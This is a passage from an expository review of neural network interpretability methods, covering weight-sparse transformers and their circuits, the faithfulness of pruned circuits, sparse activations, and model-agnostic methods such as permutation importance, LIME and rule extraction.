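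It isn't clear how serious the problem is in large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many circuits can easily get them all right. A circuit in a language model has to match probabilities over thousands of words on many prompts, which should rule out far more candidates. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations per task when they trained a network on several logical operations at once, at least up to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a great many tasks, which may reduce the ambiguity in the same way. But the GPT-2 circuits from different seeds show that some ambiguity remains in a real transformer. Since those circuits also shared many edges, a researcher could repeat the search several times and start by interpreting the edges that recur.

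## Can a network be trained sparse so that it is readable from the start?

Most of the methods so far start with a trained network and try to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use models that are interpretable in themselves for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment.

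One of her arguments is that an explanation perfectly faithful to the original model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant cannot know whether their case is one of them.

She also disputed the common assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. She wrote that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on carefully prepared tables of data with meaningful columns. Her theoretical reason was that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and a large enough set of accurate models probably includes an interpretable one. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of previous offences. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that courts use.

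This is a good reason to look for an interpretable model before settling for an opaque one, but it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists or that anyone can find it. It is also most convincing when each input is meaningful on its own, like a defendant's age. A single pixel or token means little by itself, so a network has to build up useful features over many layers.

### Making only the last layer sparse

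Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, applied part of this idea to large networks. They fitted a sparse final layer to the features that a trained network had already learned, using an elastic net, which minimises

loss + λ · (a · Σ|w| + (1 − a)/2 · Σw²)

The sum of magnitudes pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the sum of squares makes the fit more stable when features are correlated. Fitting the layer over a range of λ values gives a series of layers from dense to very sparse, and an engineer can choose one with an acceptable balance between sparsity and accuracy.

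The final layer of ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features, so each class score is a sum of 2,048 terms. Wong and colleagues reduced this to a few dozen terms per class, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet by a few percentage points. They also showed crowd workers pictures of the features behind a class score and asked them to predict how the network would respond to new images. The workers' predictions were more accurate for the sparse layer than for the dense one.

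Only this last step becomes readable, because the layers before it stay dense.

### Keeping only the largest weights during training

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained every layer. They work at OpenAI, and trained language models of the GPT-2 type on Python code. Training went as follows:

1. Start with a dense network and update the weights in the usual way.
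2. After each update, keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero.
3. Over the first half of training, gradually lower the number of weights kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

The second step is magnitude pruning, done at every training step instead of once at the end. A deleted weight can return, because training still computes an update for it. If the cutoff in a matrix is 0.02 and the next update moves a deleted weight from 0 to 0.03, that weight survives. Training can therefore keep changing which connections exist as the network learns. Zhang thought this kind of training might succeed where pruning a finished vision transformer had failed.

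Limiting each unit to a few connections should discourage a network from spreading one concept over many units. A unit in a dense layer can write a little to every channel of the *residual stream*, the running sum that later layers read. When connections are limited, spreading a concept uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues kept at least four nonzero weights in every neuron so that fewer neurons would stop responding altogether. They also allowed at most a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. Finally, they added a dense table that predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights do not have to learn which tokens commonly follow each other.

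### Finding the circuits

A sparse model can still have too many connections for anyone to read, so Gao and colleagues looked for circuits. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=` depending on whether the variable `current` is a set or a string.

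They divided the model into very small nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. These edges are much finer than those in ACDC and Edge Pruning, which connect whole attention heads and MLPs.

For each task they froze the weights and learned a mask over the nodes, using mean ablation and a penalty on the number of nodes kept. Their gates were always either open or closed, unlike Louizos's random gates, so they trained them with the gradient of a smooth curve. They then adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just reached a loss of 0.15. A circuit that always gave the correct continuation a probability of 86% would have this loss, since −log 0.86 is about 0.15. Learning masks produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by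 their gradients did.

Gao and colleagues found that, averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. This ratio held at every task loss they compared. When they fixed only the circuit's nodes at their mean values, the model did very badly on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient under mean ablation.

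The 16-fold figure counts edges, and limiting connections tends to lower that count even if a circuit has as many nodes as before. For example, the circuits in Zhang's pruned vision transformers had far fewer weights but no fewer nodes. Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a partial replication, gives better evidence that the number of nodes also falls, because it counted them. Drori trained two-layer models on short stories and tested them on three language tasks. All three sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one on two of the tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two did, and the reduction was smaller.

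Gao and colleagues also found that removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. If a layer has twice as many units and the same number of nonzero weights, each unit has half as many connections on average. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

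### How a model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which is small enough to describe in full, and it performs the task almost perfectly. The two tokens that matter are `("`, as in `print("`, and `('`.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark. It detects that a string has begun.
2. A second neuron in the same layer is positive for the double mark and negative for the single mark. It records which kind it was.
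3. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The token at the end of the string therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
4. A positive result favours a double closing mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

Suppose the head puts 90% of its attention on the opening mark, where the value is 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, and the other values are zero. The head then outputs 1.8 or −1.8, and the sign determines the answer.

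The head's query seemed to be the same for every token, which would simplify the explanation. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at a constant on all the training data. The loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the head's output to zero, so a constant query is a good approximation but not an exact one.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The same parts also affect the model in other situations through the other 32. Some of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning on all the training data, but others didn't. Still, 41 edges are few enough to examine one by one, so a researcher might be able to find such a circuit without choosing a task first.

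### An explanation that predicted mistakes

In the bracket task, the model must close a list with `]` if it is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. Gao and colleagues found that one channel detects open brackets, and an attention head averages that channel over all the tokens so far to estimate how deeply the list is nested. A second head then raises the score for `]]` if the average exceeds a threshold.

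Averages are a poor way to count, because they also depend on the length of the text. The numbers in this table are invented, with a threshold of 0.15:

| Text before the closing bracket | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
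| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |

Gao and colleagues tested the unpruned model on both kinds of misleading text, and it made the predicted mistakes. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability.

The researchers found the circuit on ordinary lists, and their explanation correctly predicted how the whole model would behave on unusual ones. This is stronger evidence than a low loss on the pruning task.

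However, the bracket circuit is less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The short description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges. To get this description, Gao and colleagues removed parts that seemed redundant and scaled up two activations to compensate. They acknowledge that such rescaling can hide superposition, although their checks suggested that the removed parts were redundant.

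Gao and colleagues describe three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's work. In the third, which handles the task with `current`, one head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues call this explanation partial. The circuits for the other 17 tasks may be harder to understand.

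### Intrinsic training and post-hoc circuits

This method combines intrinsic interpretability, from sparse weights, with post-hoc interpretability, from masks. The model is trained and run with the sparse weights, so a missing connection plays no part in its computation. The masks come after training, and the full model still runs with the nodes they leave out.

*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post by one of the study's authors, describes having to train an interpretable model as a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

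The post-hoc half has the same weakness as other masks, which is that pruning can create a computation as well as find one. Drori found four signs of this in sparse models:

- **A nonsense task.** The mask had to make the model continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". It succeeded more than 95% of the time with about 30 nodes. The real task, which was to choose "he" or "she", needed about 10.
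- **Missing attention.** In the full model, the head that chooses a pronoun attends strongly to the name. In one pruned circuit it attended equally to every token, and worked only because the remaining value channels were almost silent except on names.
- **Changed roles.** One node was negative for women's names in the pruned model but positive for men's names in the original. Another detected questions only after pruning.
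- **Wrong generalisation.** In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned on sentences where the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss did exactly that, and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut.

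Part of the problem was LayerNorm, which amplifies the few nodes that survive pruning unless researchers guard against it, as Zhang did. When Drori fixed LayerNorm's divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits grew much larger. The change improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another.

A commenter on the post suggests a further cause. In a large network, a search can delete important nodes whose effects cancel, which leaves a small set with the right output. If three deleted nodes contributed 5, −3 and −2, removing all three changes nothing, but removing only the first changes the output by 5. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the unwanted nodes to delete. A circuit passes only if it works for the worst choice, so one that leaves out three nodes like these would fail when the adversary deletes only the first.

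Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori acknowledges that mean ablation might have been more faithful, but says it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. Drori's results therefore don't refute any particular circuit that Gao and colleagues found, and the bracket circuit has independent support from the mistakes it predicted. But the results do mean that a small circuit in a sparse model needs this kind of support. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning algorithm and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile.

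Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They prefer *causal scrubbing*, which replaces an irrelevant node's activation with any value the node takes on real text, and swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. Their circuits don't fully pass this stricter test. They also consider circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, so they examined some circuits by hand.

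### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, mainly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 processor, the units designed for such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think it can never close, and they consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

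The sparse models are also not fully readable. For more complex tasks, several nodes often represent one concept together, and the same nodes contribute to other tasks. The strength of an activation can also matter, not just its presence. In the bracket circuit, one channel has different levels for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one.

Gao and colleagues couldn't keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in 2026.

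One way around this expense is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained *bridges* between the two, which translate one model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP block. Training rewards accurate translation, and it also rewards hybrid models, which start in one network and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model, giving it a string that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the quotation-type channel to its value for a single mark, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True`, which needs a colon after it. The probability of a colon also rose,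 but by less.

Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they chose both channels by hand. The tests show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that affects the right output, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit.

Making an existing dense model sparse may take less training than training a sparse model from scratch. Yan and colleagues compared the two approaches in models the size of GPT-2 Small, each with 26.8 million nonzero weights. They fitted sparse factors to the existing GPT-2 and then fine-tuned them, reaching a loss of 3.44 after 20.6 million tokens of text. A model trained sparse from scratch reached 3.45 after 2.88 billion tokens. Circuits from the two models were about equally good on two tasks. On the other two, deleting the sparse-trained model's circuits did almost no harm or even helped, so those circuits weren't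 necessary.

This doesn't settle which approach is better. The token count for the factors leaves out the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The sparse-trained model was also only about 68% sparse and had no limit on its activations, whereas the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues were about 99.9% sparse. It therefore had hundreds of times as many connections, relative to its size, as the models that produced the clearest circuits.

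### What does a single weight do?

Circuits explain a model one task at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people can understand single weights over all the text a model was trained on. For each weight, they looked for a short rule that states when it matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
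2. Show these places to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule, for example, is true if the current token is "import" or "from".
3. Restore the weight only where the rule is true, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. This is the *recovery*.
4. Restore the weight only where the rule is false, and measure the same thing. This is the *inverse*.

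The score of a rule is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose that deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true for at most half of the tokens. The second condition excludes rules that are always true, which would get a perfect score.

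Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, another small dense model. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers. The strictest measure, in the last column, tests each rule on ten new pieces of text and requires a reliably high average score.

| Model | Interpretable on the text used to write the rule | On one new text | Reliably, on ten new texts |
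|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In Pythia, a dense control, 12% of weights seemed to have a rule on the original text, but almost none of those rules held up reliably elsewhere. The abstract's figure of 12 to 31% interpretable weights in a sparse model matches none of these columns, so the rates in the last column are a safer summary.

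Some of the gap may be because a single weight matters more in a sparse model. A weight in a dense network often has such a small effect that no rule could score well reliably. But when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, the sparse models still did better. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter of those in the sparse models had a reliable rule. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

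They also conclude that the great majority of the parameters in sparse models are explained, but this counts the weights that are zero. In a model that is 99% sparse, the claim would be true even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights. By the strictest measure, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model remain unexplained. Some of these may have a simple role that can't be expressed in the rules, because most rules cover only a token and its immediate neighbours. For instance, a weight that matters only inside an open string would probably count as unexplained.

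A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it does. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. This is close to Lipton's decomposability, since each part of the neuron has its own meaning. A full explanation would still need to describe how the neuron combines these parts and what later layers do with the result.

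### Sparse activations are a different constraint

A network can also be sparse in its activations, so that only a few units respond to any one input, while all its weights remain. In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) claim that extreme sparsity of this kind makes interpretability collapse. Their results concern sparse activations in small image networks, so they aren't evidence against sparse weights.

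Roy and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct simple computer-generated images. They attached a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a network's activations using a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. It had 8,192 units, and they reduced the number active at once from 500 to 50 over 50 rounds of training. They call a unit dead if it responds to fewer than 1 in 1,000 images. By the end, 34.4% of the units were dead on a dataset of black-and-white shapes, and 62.7% on one of coloured scenes. With an L1 penalty, another way of enforcing sparsity, the figures were 41.7% and 90.6%. Training for another 100 rounds revived almost none of the dead units.

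They also counted specialised units, which carry a lot of information about one property of the image, such as the colour of the wall. On the coloured scenes, the number of specialised units fell from 905 to 328, mostly because units died. About 7,800 units were alive at the start and 3,060 at the end, but the share of living units that were specialised changed little, from 11.6% to 10.7%. (The paper's two tables give different counts for the black-and-white shapes.) Only six properties vary in the coloured scenes, so it isn't clear that a network needs thousands of living units to describe them.

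*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories and found that sparse activations made units much easier to interpret. Each MLP layer has 8,192 units, and only the 8 with the largest activations can respond to a token. That is a smaller share than in the image networks, yet only 3.5% of the units were dead. One reason may be that training regularly gave inactive units new random weights, although Roy and colleagues also tried to revive dead units.

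Korznikov and colleagues scored the units by having a language model describe what activates each one, then use the description to predict whether the unit would respond to new examples. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Sparse activations, 8,192 units per layer | 86.6% |
| Dense, same number of units | 66.7% |
| Dense, same loss on new text | 60.5% |

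The comparison with an equally wide dense model shows that the improvement didn't come from having more units. The sparse model also had small circuits for single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it gave "eat" a probability of 98%. Keeping 11 MLP units and setting the rest to zero preserved 95% of that probability, and deleting those 11 reduced it to a fifth. For 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 units. But Korznikov and colleagues searched for each circuit using zero ablation on only the prompt it was meant to explain, so Drori's concerns apply here too.

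The same study provides some of the best evidence so far that superposition can produce polysemantic units in a model of real language. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense unit drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense unit combined sparse units for body parts, for verbs after "they" and for expressions of time. Compressing many specialised units into fewer can therefore produce mixed meanings, though this doesn't prove that ordinary dense models acquire them in the same way.

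Sparse activations make it easier to tell what a unit detects, but they don't reduce its connections. Each unit in the children's-story model still takes input from all 256 channels of the residual stream, so how it detects something is hard to follow even when what it detects is known. In the quotation circuit, by contrast, a reader can check every weight. Gao and colleagues found that limiting activations as well as weights helped up to a point, beyond which further limits worsened the trade-off between the model's ability and the size of its circuits.

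## Can a model-agnostic method give the same understanding?

Someone who can send inputs to a model but can't access its internals can't prune it, but can still use model-agnostic methods, which need only inputs and outputs. These methods can show which inputs affect the model's answers and what would change those answers. But they can't distinguish two models that produce the same answers in different ways. To do that, an analyst has to examine the models' internal parts.

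Most of these methods follow a pattern that *Methods Overview* credits to Scholbeck and colleagues (2020):

1. Take a sample of data.
2. Change some of the inputs.
3. Collect the model's predictions for the changed data.
4. Combine the results into a summary.

Ablation keeps the inputs fixed and changes the network. Model-agnostic methods keep the network fixed and change the inputs.

### Shuffling one feature

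Permutation importance changes the data by shuffling one column. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page from the documentation of a Python library, describes the calculation:

1. Compute the model's score *s* on the data, such as its accuracy.
2. Shuffle the values of feature *j* among the examples and compute the score again. Do this K times.
3. Subtract the average of the new scores from the original one:

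importance of j = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

If a loan model is correct for 90% of applicants, but for only 84%, 82% and 83% after three shuffles of income, the importance of income is the average drop, 7 percentage points. Shuffling keeps the overall distribution of incomes but breaks the link between each income and the rest of the applicant's record. *Introduction to Feature Importance* points out that not having to retrain the model saves a lot of computation when the model is complex.

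Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio instead:

model reliance = (expected loss with the feature scrambled) / (expected loss otherwise)

A value of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means scrambling makes no difference. A ratio is easier to compare across models with different losses, but it is undefined for a model that makes no errors.

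Shuffling features one at a time has the same weakness as deleting units one at a time. Suppose a dataset contains two identical columns, a and b, which are 0 or 1 equally often, and a model outputs "yes" if a + b exceeds 0.5. Shuffling a alone changes only a quarter of the outputs on average, because the output stays "yes" whenever b is 1. Shuffling both columns in the same order changes half. Shuffling can also create impossible people, such as a 25-year-old who has owned a house for 30 years, and we may learn little about a model's predictions for real applicants from its predictions for them.

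Fisher and colleagues used their measure to study COMPAS, the proprietary system that predicts rearrest. They considered a large class of models and calculated the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex among those that imitated COMPAS's scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. The conclusion assumes that at least one good imitation relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. But pruning couldn't have answered the question at all, because the researchers had no access to the system.

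### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a single prediction. For a piece of text, it works like this:

1. Describe the text by the words it contains.
2. Make altered copies, each with some of the words removed at random.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its similarity to the original.
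5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the words that remain, using at most K words.

The fitted model g minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original text, z is an altered copy, and f(z) is the model's output for that copy. The list z′ has a one for each word kept and a zero for each word removed, so it masks the input instead of the network. D is the distance between x and z. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.018, so an error on the nearer copy counts more than 40 times as much. The penalty Ω is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. For images, LIME removes patches of similar pixels instead of words.

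Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" when it detected snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing the patches that LIME highlighted as important, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may come from a second look.

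Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", removing patches can't reveal the reason, because the colour covers the whole image. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will describe it well there. An analyst can measure how well g fits the altered copies and report that alongside the explanation.

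### Comparing different models

Because these methods ignore a model's structure, analysts can apply them to any two models and compare the results. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One classified 94.0% of test messages correctly and the other 88.6%. But the first relied on accidents of the dataset, such as the word "Posting" in the message headers, which appeared in 22% of the training examples and nearly always in those about atheism. On a new collection of web pages it was only 57.3% accurate, compared with 69.0% for the other, so people going by test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. Workers who saw explanations for the two side by side were good at choosing the better one, although they weren't experts in machine learning.

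The position paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) compares two even less similar models, a logistic regression with a coefficient for each word and a recurrent network that processes whole sentences. For the sentence "This is not bad", LIME describes both as lists of weighted words. The recurrent network's explanation gives positive weights to both "not" and "bad" because the combination makes the sentence positive. A mask over the network's units would have no counterpart in the regression.

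### Two networks with the same function

The disadvantage of ignoring structure is clear from the three-unit network used in earlier sections:

y = h₁ + h₂ + 0.2 h₃, where h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x₁) and h₃ = ReLU(x₂)

A network with only two units computes the same function:

y = 2 ReLU(x₁) + 0.2 ReLU(x₂)

The two outputs are equal for every possible input, so no series of queries can distinguish the networks. For the table, we assume that the inputs are 0 or 1 equally often and that the answer is "yes" if y exceeds 0.5.

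| | Three units | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by redrawing x₁ at random | Half, on average | Half, on average |
| Answers changed by redrawing x₂ at random | None | None |
| Linear model fitted to the outputs | 2x₁ + 0.2x₂ | 2x₁ + 0.2x₂ |
| Answers changed by setting one unit that carries x₁ to zero | None | Half |

Only the last row, which requires access to the units, reveals that one network has a spare copy of x₁.

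Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, think attribution methods should give the same attributions for networks that compute the same function, a property they call implementation invariance. An attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and they argue that this has nothing to do with how the network is implemented. Training may also reach either of two equivalent sets of weights by chance, and chance seems a poor reason for the explanation to change. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly argues that attributions without this property may reflect unimportant aspects of a model's structure.

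That is convincing for questions about inputs. A refused loan applicant has no reason to care how many units carry their income. But the spare copy matters to an engineer who wants to stop the network from using x₁, because h₂ would still carry x₁ after h₁ was deleted.

A method with access to a network's internals can still miss the spare copy. Computing gradients requires such access, but the gradient of y with respect to x₁ is 2 in both networks whenever x₁ is 1. A method has to examine the units separately to find the copy.

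### Rules from a pruned network

Researchers have also tried to replace networks with rules, and pruning can help with this. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, trained small networks on artificial records of people with nine attributes, including age, salary and make of car. In one problem, a person belongs to Group A in three cases: under 40 with a salary of 50,000–100,000, from 40 to 59 with 75,000–125,000, or 60 and over with 25,000–75,000. The method has five steps:

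1. Code each record as 86 zeros and ones, and train a network with four hidden units and a penalty on its weights.
2. Delete the links with the least influence and retrain. Repeat until accuracy would fall below 90%.
3. Sort each hidden unit's activations into a few levels, and check that the network is still accurate when the levels replace the exact values.
4. List the output for every combination of levels, and write rules for the combinations that give Group A.
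5. Find which inputs produce each level, and substitute them into those rules.

Pruning reduced 386 links to 17, leaving three hidden units and seven inputs. (The paper's own formula for the number of links gives 356 for the unpruned network.) The units had three, two and three levels, so there were 18 combinations to list. These produced four rules for Group A, with everyone else in Group B. One rule puts people in Group A if they are 60 or over, earn at least 25,000 and receive commission. In these records only people who earn less than 75,000 receive commission, so this rule matches the third case in the definition. Together the four rules are equivalent to the whole definition. C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, needed 18 rules for the same problem.

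Lu and colleagues write in their introduction that rules extracted from networks usually have a lower error rate than those from decision trees, but their results don't support this. On test data, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three of eight problems, equally accurate on one and less accurate on four. The networks' largest lead was 100% against 96.0%, on the problem described above, and their largest deficit was 91.4% against 93.6%.

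The coding of the records also made that problem easier. Salaries came in bands of 25,000 and ages in bands of ten years, so every cut-off in the true definition was at the edge of a band. C4.5's rules contain cut-offs such as 98,469, which suggests that it had to find them among the raw salaries. On a harder problem, each of the network's five rules for Group A correctly classified between 78% and 100% of the people it covered in a test of 10,000 records.

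The final rules refer only to inputs, so someone could in principle have found them without looking inside the network. But inspecting the pruned network proves that 79 of the inputs can't affect the output, because they have no remaining connection to it. The other seven inputs are each 0 or 1, so they have at most 128 combinations. Someone with access only to the outputs could vary the 79 inputs in thousands of records and see no change, but an untested combination might still change the output. The proof applies only to the pruned and retrained network, and the original network may have used some of those 79 inputs.

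### Rules and surrogates from outputs alone

Other methods don't look inside the network. *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) describes BIO-RE, a method by Taha and Ghosh that extracts rules from the inputs and outputs of any kind of network. The same researchers also proposed two methods that examine the links inside the network. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik fitted a decision tree to a network's predictions. Distillation similarly trains a student model to reproduce the original model's outputs instead of the correct labels. If people can understand the student, it can serve as a surrogate for the original.

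A student of the three-unit network might learn the rule "yes if x₁ is 1", which gets all four answers right and is easier to understand than any mask over the units. But the rule doesn't describe the network's two copies of x₁ or the small contribution from x₂.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a surrogate covering every input of a complicated model may be too large to read or too simple to be accurate. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) illustrates this trade-off with medical data. Existing global surrogates matched the model's predictions in 70% of cases. A collection of local surrogates matched them in 90% of the cases it covered, but it covered only 40–50% of all cases. Out of 100 patients, the global surrogate would be wrong about the model's predictions for 30, while the local ones would be wrong for 4 or 5 and offer no explanation for at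 least 50. Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models applies to both approaches, since a patient can't know whether their explanation is one of the wrong ones.

### Familiar data and new data

A surrogate that agrees with a model on familiar data may disagree on new data. Suppose x₁ is 0 and x₂ takes a new value, 3. The three-unit network outputs 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which means "yes". The rule "yes if x₁ is 1" gives "no", and so does the subnetwork that keeps only h₁. The contribution from x₂ never affected an answer on the original four inputs, so a method that checked only those answers could drop it.

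Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this in small transformers. They trained two-layer models to close each bracket with the right type in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the second layer's attention head in three ways. One kept only the main directions of variation in its queries and keys, another replaced each query and key with the nearest of a few typical ones, and the third made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token.

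With only four dimensions left in the queries and keys, the simplified model gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified versions kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail needed for new patterns.

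A simplified model can also do better than the original. One that attended to only a single token was faithful to the original except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. On those sequences, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version slightly more often, so a researcher who studied only the simplified version would overestimate the original's accuracy.

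The results were similar for larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one head that seemed to help with copying earlier words, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original model's 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on other programming languages. But they found no such gap for Java code nested more deeply than the training code, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

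The experiments didn't test pruning, and they used small models with only one component simplified at a time. There is reason to expect masks to behave somewhat differently, because a mask keeps parts based on their effect on the output. Keeping the main directions of variation favours whatever varies most, even if it hardly affects the output. A mask could therefore keep a weak signal that matters, but only if it matters on the examples used to choose the mask.

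Many of Drori's circuits for choosing pronouns worked only on the kind of sentence used to find them, which is direct evidence that masks can fail in this way.

Even if the pruned network replaces the original, a disagreement between the two may mean that the pruned network is worse on unusual inputs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that their results may be similar to those of a 2019 study by Hooker and others, in which pruning image classifiers mostly harmed performance on a particular subset of images, which people also tended to find harder to classify. This kind of damage could occur even when average accuracy hardly changes.

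### How reliable are LIME and SHAP?

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known way of using Shapley values to explain single predictions. Its model-agnostic version, KernelSHAP, replaces some features with values from other examples and estimates each feature's contribution to the prediction from the resulting changes. KernelSHAP and LIME both use random samples, so running either twice on the same prediction can give different explanations.

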